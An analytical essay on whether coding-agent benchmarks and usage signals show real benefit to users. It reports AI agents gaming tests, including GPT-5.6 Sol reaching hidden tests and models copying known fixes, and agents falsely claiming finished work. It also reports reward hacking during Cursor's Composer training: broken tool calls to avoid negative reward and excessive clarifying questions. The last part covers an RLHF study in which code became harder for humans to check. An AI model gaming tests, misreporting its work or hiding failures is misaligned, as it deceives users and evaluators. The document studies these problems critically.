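If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but its audits also give reason to doubt many of the models' successes.

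When a test rejects correct work, an ordinary user sees what looks like a failure by the agent. They may then ask the agent to fix code that was already right, or switch to another agent for no good reason.

### When agents game the tests

Test-gaming is passing a test by exploiting how it works instead of doing the task. It can greatly distort results, as it did when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) reported in June detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

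Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| How the detected cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, because METR discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure comes closest to measuring how often the model does the task as asked, which is what a user wants to know. But it may understate what Sol can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Any cheating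 that METR missed would make even the lowest figure too high.

METR concluded from other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Models sometimes game a test that they could have passed honestly. Hyrax (2026) describes research on SWE-Bench Pro by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks with a looked-up fix had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14. If blocking access changed nothing else, the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up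 the answer.

Looking up a fix isn't necessarily bad for users, either. Someone whose program has a known bug would be glad if the agent found the published solution. But it is a problem for a benchmark, because the score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on new problems that have no solution yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions.

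Some studies of coding agents find little gaming. In *TensorBench*, language models reviewed the agents' work and judged at most 1.5% of the attempts adversarial for five of the seven agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) looked for tampering in 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps, but the task had asked them to write new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no project passed its edited tests while failing the original ones. False reports were a greater risk to users in that experiment, which confirmed 13 cases where an agent claimed to have finished but hidden tests showed that it hadn't.

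How much agents game tests probably depends on their training, how hard the task is, and whether they can find the tests. METR says the wording of the instructions can matter too. If developers train an agent on its test results and don't notice the gaming, they reward the agent as though it had solved the problem. Training on user feedback can likewise reward an agent for winning approval without doing better work.

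### What the user sees and what helps

In each of the four cases, the user first sees a passing test, so she has no reason to stop using the agent. Anthropic's "verified success" measure could also count the session as a success. How soon the user discovers the problem depends on its cause.

| Cause | What the user sees at first | What may reveal the problem | What could catch it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
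| Missing case | A program that usually works | An unusual customer, date or file | More varied tests, including ones the agent hasn't seen |
| Misread request | A finished result of the wrong kind | An attempt to use it | Review by someone who knows what the user wanted |
| Damage outside the tested area | The new feature works | An older feature breaks | The full test suite, and a comparison with the old version |
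| Code written to satisfy the test | A perfect score | Almost any new input | Tests that the agent can't see or change |

A misread request is the failure most likely to affect usage, because the user often notices it as soon as she tries the result. Damage to an older feature may go unnoticed for months, and when she finds it, she may not connect it to the agent's change.

Hidden tests make gaming harder only if they stay hidden, and the results for Sol show that this is not guaranteed. If the same person writes the hidden and visible tests, both sets can leave out the same cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls additional tests one-sided evidence because they can show that a patch is wrong but can't prove that it is correct.

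An easy way to find weak tests is to run them on an attempt that does nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports doing this on a large benchmark with an agent that only repeated its instructions. In the shop owner's case, a function that returned her list unchanged would pass two of her three tests, so those two are weak evidence that a function removes duplicates.

Independent review can recover much of the information lost when tests are gamed. In the earlier example, an attempt that passed the tests had only a 51% chance of having solved the problem. If a reviewer approves 90% of the solved attempts that passed and 30% of the unsolved ones that passed, 76% of the approved attempts are solved. This assumes that the reviewer judges the work separately from the tests. A reviewer who approves work just because it passed adds no information, and an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes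 as the AI that wrote the code.

Review also takes time and rejects some good work, as when METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the changes their projects had already merged. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends recording how many correct patches a check keeps, how many cases it leaves undecided and what resources it uses, as well as how many wrong patches it catches. The paper also notes that larger test suites and comparisons with a known fix reveal different faults, so neither can fully replace the other.

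A trial in real use can cover needs that nobody thought to put in a test. A company might run the new version beside the old one for a month and compare the results before relying on it. The trial covers only what happens during that month, so a trial in June would miss a fault in the year-end accounts. The shop owner could run the script on a copy of her customer list and read the entries it removes. If there are 40, this takes a few minutes, and she may well notice that Luis Ruiz is a real customer.

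## Whether a finished coding task leaves the user better off

The shop owner could be worse off overall even if her script now keeps both Ana and Luis Ruiz and every other program she gets from the agent is correct. This could happen if she would have done the jobs faster by hand, or if the programs take up her time later.

If working with and without the assistant would produce an equally useful program, we can measure most of the net benefit in time:

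net benefit = time without the assistant − time with it − extra time the program takes up later

A shop owner can measure the time she spends with the assistant, including writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. But she does each job only once, so she has to guess how long it would have taken without the assistant. The extra time often comes after a developer has already counted her session as a success.

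Suppose an agent helps a programmer finish a task in 60 minutes that would have taken him 90 minutes alone. The program is correct but harder to follow than one he would have written, so each later change takes him 10 minutes longer. If he never changes the program, he saves 30 minutes. After three changes he has saved nothing, and after ten he has lost 70 minutes. A usage record from the day he finished would look the same in all three cases.

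### Working more slowly and feeling faster

The clearest test of whether programmers can judge their own time savings dates from early 2025, when coding agents were far weaker than they are now. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

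For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers described each task before the flip, so access to AI couldn't distort the result by changing which tasks they picked.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
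|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

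The finished work was mostly good in both conditions. The developers submitted it to their projects, which have strict reviews, and made the changes that reviewers asked for. Anyone who judged the AI tools by merged pull requests would have counted these tasks as successes without noticing the lost time.

The developers' time estimates for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but the developers misjudged the effect of AI on those times. This makes sense if people learn how long their tasks take by doing them, but never do the same task both with and without AI.

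Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions in Cursor. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the work by hand.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Retention and the developers' own opinions were therefore both favourable, even though the tool had slowed them down. The acceptance rate looks less favourable, but it couldn't have revealed the slowdown by itself, because one good suggestion may save more time than several bad ones waste.

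The slowdown may not apply to most programming, even with the tools of that time. The projects had over a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew them very well. Moderate evidence suggests that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The developers also reported their own working times, although Becker and colleagues checked these against some of the recordings. The result that carries over best to other settings is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much time the developers thought they had saved and what the trial measured.

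### Developers who refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, the same organisation began a second trial with newer tools. In February 2026, it published results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, allowing AI cut completion time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

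METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would help most, or at least those that developers expected it to help most.

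A trial could understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on the tasks they withhold and 4% on the ones they submit. If the withheld tasks would take up 30% of their working time without AI, the true saving is about 18%, but the trial's estimate would be 4%.

Other problems make the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

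Refusing to work without a tool is a very strong usage signal. It shows that these developers expected a large benefit or strongly disliked working without it. But it doesn't show that the tool saves them time, since the developers in the first trial also expected a benefit and still believed afterwards that they had benefited.

METR still thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than it had a year before. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current agents. A precise new estimate may be hard to get, because the developers who rely most on AI are the least willing to work without it for comparison.

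### Saving time on work that isn't worth much

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate net benefit if AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build a dashboard of her data. It takes her an hour and would have taken ten by hand, so she reports working ten times as fast. But without AI she would never have built it. If the dashboard saves her only half an hour, she has lost half an hour overall.

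METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

These answers may still be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been better calibrated, or may have put too much weight on one old result.

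The respondents weren't a random sample either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came from its own networks. Still, the gap between speed and value is a reason to doubt usage measures that count every finished task equally, since they give the dashboard the same weight as a program that a whole team relies on.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

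Companies may care more about how much their programmers produce than how long each task takes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year.

The researchers followed 802 developers and almost 200,000 pull requests. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target. The median size also rose from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

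AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compared developers only with coworkers who hadn't started yet, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

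Every common usage measure at this company would have looked excellent. More developers used the tools, and used them more heavily, and projects accepted 85% of their pull requests, down from 91%. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is cheap if it saves an engineer even an hour.

A larger cost may have fallen on the people who review the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company increasingly left the checking to automated reviewers:

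| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests also tripled, with about 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that human reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

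This made a merged pull request weaker evidence of success, because a second person was less likely to have looked at the code. Similarly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

Reviewers may also be looking less closely at code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of human review comments per 1,000 lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of the earlier level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for those without. Some pull requests in the second group may have involved AI that left no trace. Reviewers may also be making about as many comments per change as before, but on much longer changes, which would lower the rate without any loss of care.

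### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are only a step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases, which are finished versions of a program with a version number. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less widespread, and compared how their output changed.

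The estimates below are for developers who use all three kinds of tool in the study: automatic suggestions, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

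Releases rose by only 30%, although commits rose by 180% and lines of code by even more. A company that judged its tools by lines of code would therefore overestimate their effect on releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to a human bottleneck. Agents write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between each step's output and the human effort the next step needs. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero means it can't at all. At 0.25, extra code does little good without extra human effort.

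A simple version of this kind of model shows how strong the limit is. Suppose code and human effort matter equally, and set the starting amount of each to 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of a step is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but any mix in which human effort matters will have some ceiling.

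The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and the share that failed to reach even a modest audience rose. The added applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

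Counting releases probably understates the benefit in some ways. One release can contain more new features than another, and a company's internal tools may never be released publicly. Someone who builds a small program for herself may gain a great deal without adding to any of these counts except lines of code. The sample for releases is also fairly small, because it includes only developers who had released something shortly before they adopted a tool. Neither figure measures net benefit, but the 30% probably comes much closer than the 180%.

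### Defects that appear after the count

Some harms appear too late for any of these measures to include them, and security flaws are the clearest example. The security benchmarks showed that agents can write code that works but is insecure, which usually doesn't harm the user until somebody attacks the program.

This can make an agent harmful on average even though nearly all of its users are right to be pleased with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves each user 200 hours a year, but its code leads to a break-in for one user in 20, who loses 5,000 hours of work as a result. The break-ins average out to a loss of 250 hours per user, which turns the 200 hours saved into a net loss of 50. But 19 out of 20 users still come out 200 hours ahead and have no reason to stop, so the agent would keep 95% of its users even if every victim left.

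Ordinary bugs can also make the usage figures look better. A company that counts merged pull requests records one when an agent adds a feature that works, but two if the feature breaks a month later and the agent repairs it.

A study by He and colleagues found that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened about 2.6 times as many pull requests that fixed bugs and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old problems, which would be a benefit, or new ones that AI had introduced, which would be a harm.

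Their other checks are more reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly across the company. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but two weeks is too short to catch a fault in the year-end accounts, and the share of undone changes leaves out bad changes that nobody has noticed.

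A better test would trace each bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. Researchers would have to track human-written and AI-written code for the same length of time after it was written, because bugs in older code have had longer to appear. Otherwise, AI-written code at a company that recently started using agents would seem very reliable just because it was new.

Poor maintainability (code that is hard to change later) is another delayed cost, and the evidence on it is mixed. He and colleagues cite their earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor as showing a lasting trade-off between speed and quality. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no maintainability penalty when developers worked on code others had written with AI. Both findings could be true if the penalty depends on how carefully people use the tool or on how large the project is.

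The gains also seem smaller where there is more old code to maintain. At the company He and colleagues studied, starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and that 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. Even so, the result fits the 2025 trial, where developers worked more slowly with AI on large projects that were about ten years old.

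### Correct code that its owner doesn't understand

In the earlier example, the programmer lost his 30 minutes because he found the agent's code hard to follow. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether this happens. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited their code directly. The rest got a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines of code, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

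The students had 50 minutes to build the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it. They had to recognise which parts it contained and say what certain lines did or what would happen if those lines changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

The students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is conventionally considered a large effect. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming built games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they still scored worse on the comprehension questions, so a correct program no longer indicated how much the student knew.

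The agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group at adding features, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better at extending them. The agent users' weaker understanding offset much of the advantage of starting from better code.

Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, while those who let changes through automatically scored 62%. Each figure comes from only six or seven students, and those who approved changes file by file also knew more at the start. Even so, the comparison gives some reason to doubt acceptance rate as a measure of benefit to the user, because accepting every change automatically produces the highest possible rate, and the students who did so showed the weakest understanding.

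The study may exaggerate how much lost understanding matters in practice. Its participants were students doing a small task with an older model, GPT-4.1, and most people who build something with an agent can use the agent again to change it. Lost understanding will matter most when the agent gets stuck, when the work is too confidential to share with it, or when a person has to judge whether its changes are safe. The shop owner, who couldn't read the code in the first place, may have little understanding to lose.

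### Trading speed for ease

Users may know about some of these drawbacks and accept them. A developer might reasonably prefer a tool that makes work slower but less tiring. Ease is part of being better off, and a measure based only on time leaves it out.

Becker and colleagues consider whether so many developers kept using Cursor because it made work feel easier. One developer said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. The researchers think it unlikely that developers kept using it only because they misjudged their speed. In the second trial, one developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

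The developers in the 2025 trial probably weren't deliberately trading speed for ease, however, because they thought they were getting both. We don't know how many would have kept using Cursor if they had known that it made their tasks take 19% longer. Researchers could find out by showing developers their own measured times and seeing who continues.

The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* are a better example of an informed choice. They recognised that they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they still preferred it to the chatbot. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to do harm in the long run. But these ratings concern the first task, when nobody had yet needed to change the code without the agent.

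Some developers evidently also rely on a tool they know is unreliable. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) analysed almost 15,000 posts on Cursor's official forum. The share of posts in which the writer treated Cursor as their main code editor rose from 13% in mid-2023 to 27% in late 2025, yet 69% of the posts about its dependability were negative. People often visit such forums to report problems, so typical users may be happier with it.

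METR tried to put a price on this reliance in a survey. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. It suggests taking the tools away from some respondents for a month in a future survey, so that the answers have consequences. That would show how much people value the tools, including for making work easier, but respondents could still be wrong about how much time the tools save them.

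The other defence of heavy use is that a lot of code doesn't need to last. If the programmer in the earlier example never changes his program, it doesn't matter that each change would have taken 10 minutes longer. Balepur and colleagues accept that quick results may be enough for a personal project done for fun. Similarly, the shop owner can look at her printed address labels and delete the script.

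This defence works as long as people throw the code away. If the shop owner runs the script every December and starts to depend on it, the later problems return. Even a script she runs once can do lasting damage if it mishandles her customers' details.

An easy choice may also burden somebody else. At the company with the doubled target, developers could open more pull requests, while each reviewer had twice as many to review. In a business that sells software, a security hole may harm customers, and the employer pays for the agent. So a developer may keep using the agent because she rightly believes it makes her own work better, even if it leaves the company as a whole worse off.

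## What happens when usage signals are used to train coding assistants

A company that records which code people keep can use the record to compare coding agents or to train one. Comparing agents doesn't change their behaviour, but training on the record repeatedly adjusts the agent towards whatever makes people keep more code, whether or not the code is better.

In the earlier model of noticed and unnoticed failures, apparent success is 1 − d(1 − p). It can rise because the agent gets more tasks right (a higher p) or because users notice fewer of its failures (a lower d). Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises apparent success from 80% to 90%:

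| | Tasks right (p) | Failures noticed (d) | Apparent success | Unnoticed failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| After, if the agent solves more tasks | 80% | 50% | 90% | 10 |
| After, if its failures are harder to notice | 60% | 25% | 90% | 30 |

The signal improves by ten points in both cases, so the company can't tell from the signal alone which one it has.

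The formula also suggests when each result is more likely. Raising p by one point adds d points to apparent success, while lowering d by one point, by hiding more failures from users, adds 1 − p points. If the agent gets 90% of its tasks right and users notice 90% of its failures, raising p adds nine times as much as lowering d by the same amount. On harder tasks, where the agent gets 40% right and users notice 30% of its failures, lowering d adds twice as much as raising p. Training on user reactions should therefore be safest when the agent is already good and its failures are obvious. The result also depends on how easily training can change each quantity, and it may be easier to make an agent sound confident than to make it solve harder problems.

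### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor has published fairly detailed accounts of training models on its users' reactions. The simplest case is Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept.

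Bad suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when people are unlikely to accept what it has. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If q is the chance that the programmer accepts, then:

expected reward for showing = 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training therefore pushes Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. Cursor releases each new version to users and trains the next one on their reactions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

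The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number they reject would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but these figures don't indicate that Tab produced more code worth accepting.

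A company can raise its acceptance rate without improving its suggestions, by showing them only when programmers are likely to accept them. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot scored each moment on 11 facts, such as whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

Acceptance can also be a crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of this kind of training, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. A user who reads a long suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it is therefore counted as rejecting it. Training on such a signal would favour code that people can approve at a glance. Cursor's post doesn't give the time limit for Cursor Tab.

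### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its model for coding agents. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor had mostly trained such models in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer that runs the agent's commands quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

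Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from these sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version on several sets of test tasks, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become much worse.
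5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed means the reactions come from the version that Cursor is training, or one very close to it. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor evaluated the method with an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or any margin of error. If the first figure is a relative change and users had been keeping, for example, 65 of every 100 edits, they would now keep between 66 and 67.

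These small gains could all come from a higher p. But a lower d would also make edits persist and complaints fall, and faster responses might put users in a better mood. The post reports no independent test of whether the edits that persisted were correct.

In another Cursor post, *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures much like those in the A/B test. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools.) The first is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed periods of time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether they were satisfied. A pasted error report is a reliable sign of failure. If the user moves on to the next feature, Heule and Katz call it a strong sign that the agent did its job. But users also move on when they haven't noticed a problem, so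 a reward based on this measure would also credit the agent for code with bugs that users missed.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score through behaviour that the developer didn't want.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted instructions that an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer began to send broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't receive a negative reward. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success, trying the task scores −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call effectively scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. The post doesn't explain how the problem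 was discovered.

The second case was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. A good agent asks when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too often, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had done nothing. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward, but it hasn't published the new formula.

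In both cases the agent could avoid a negative score by doing something that scored zero. Cursor had deliberately given Tab the same option, and it counted the result as an improvement when Tab learned to show nothing and suggestions fell by 21%. But it counted it as a fault when Composer learned to ask questions instead of editing. The two cases differ because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion, but one who asks for a repair and gets a question still needs the repair.

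In both cases, Composer was keeping its likely failures out of the score, not solving more tasks or hiding its mistakes from users. Neither case clearly matches one of the two outcomes in the table above, so a company also has to check which sessions its signal leaves out.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Cursor acknowledges that reward hacking is a greater risk when it trains on live use, because the model can exploit any fault in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But Jackson and colleagues argue that the hacking is also harder to miss. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing outside the test contradicts it, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if they can't. If the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each hack reveals a flaw in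 the reward that needs fixing.

This argument has some merit, since users have needs that no test suite covers. In simulated training for a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from real projects and had the model rebuild them, with the project's tests as the reward. Cursor reports that training on such tasks at a large scale also led to unexpected reward hacking. However, The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found these problems with monitoring tools. So a developer can find cheating in a simulation by checking more than the score, without waiting for users to complain.

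The argument is weakest in assuming that the reward captures what users want, because the reward can measure only what they do. For most interactions, Composer gets that feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor's own examples also don't show that users exposed the hacks. Cursor found the excessive questions through monitoring, and it doesn't explain how the broken tool calls were discovered. Each user may have found the question she received reasonable, and only someone who could see thousands of sessions would know that Composer was asking far more often than before.

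Cursor also has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells the editor that supplies the data, and a rival with fewer users can't easily copy the method. According to The Indian Express, Cursor's annual revenue is reportedly more than $2 billion, and SpaceX announced plans in April 2026 to buy the company for $60 billion. Cursor's account is more credible because it includes two embarrassing failures, but Cursor had already found and fixed both.

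Users do expose some failures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes how people complained for two months that Claude Code had become worse before Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the harness. One fault kept deleting the record of Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. None of the faults came from training, but the case suggests that users can notice a real problem long before the company finds its cause. In two months, a five-hour training cycle could produce almost 290 new versions.

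Users probably wouldn't complain about some other failures. The shop owner would complain about a script that stops with an error message but keep one that silently skips records. Training on her reactions would therefore reward the worse script and make the agent more likely to skip records. The same could happen with security holes, false reports that the tests passed, and bugs that appear at the end of the year. There is no public evidence that Composer's training has had these effects, but Cursor's published measures wouldn't reveal them.

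Cursor expects agents to work longer before they return to the user. It argues that feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. That seems right for a visible result such as a web page, but with a large change to a database, the user will have more to check at once and may check a smaller share of it.

### An experiment with quick checks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training can lower d for code. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people approve of. The experiment used a small coding model and a set of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

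The researchers had too few human judgments of code to train on, so they used a substitute. In a pilot study, people usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

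Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. They earned up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

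Students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. The second row of the table, which covers puzzles that the model got wrong both times, measures the students' detection rate, d, almost directly. It fell from about 70% to about 52%.

The students spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazier. But the newer programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so students found them hard to follow and relied on their tests. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the puzzle's full tests but failed the first test the student wrote. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full tests but passed every test the student tried.

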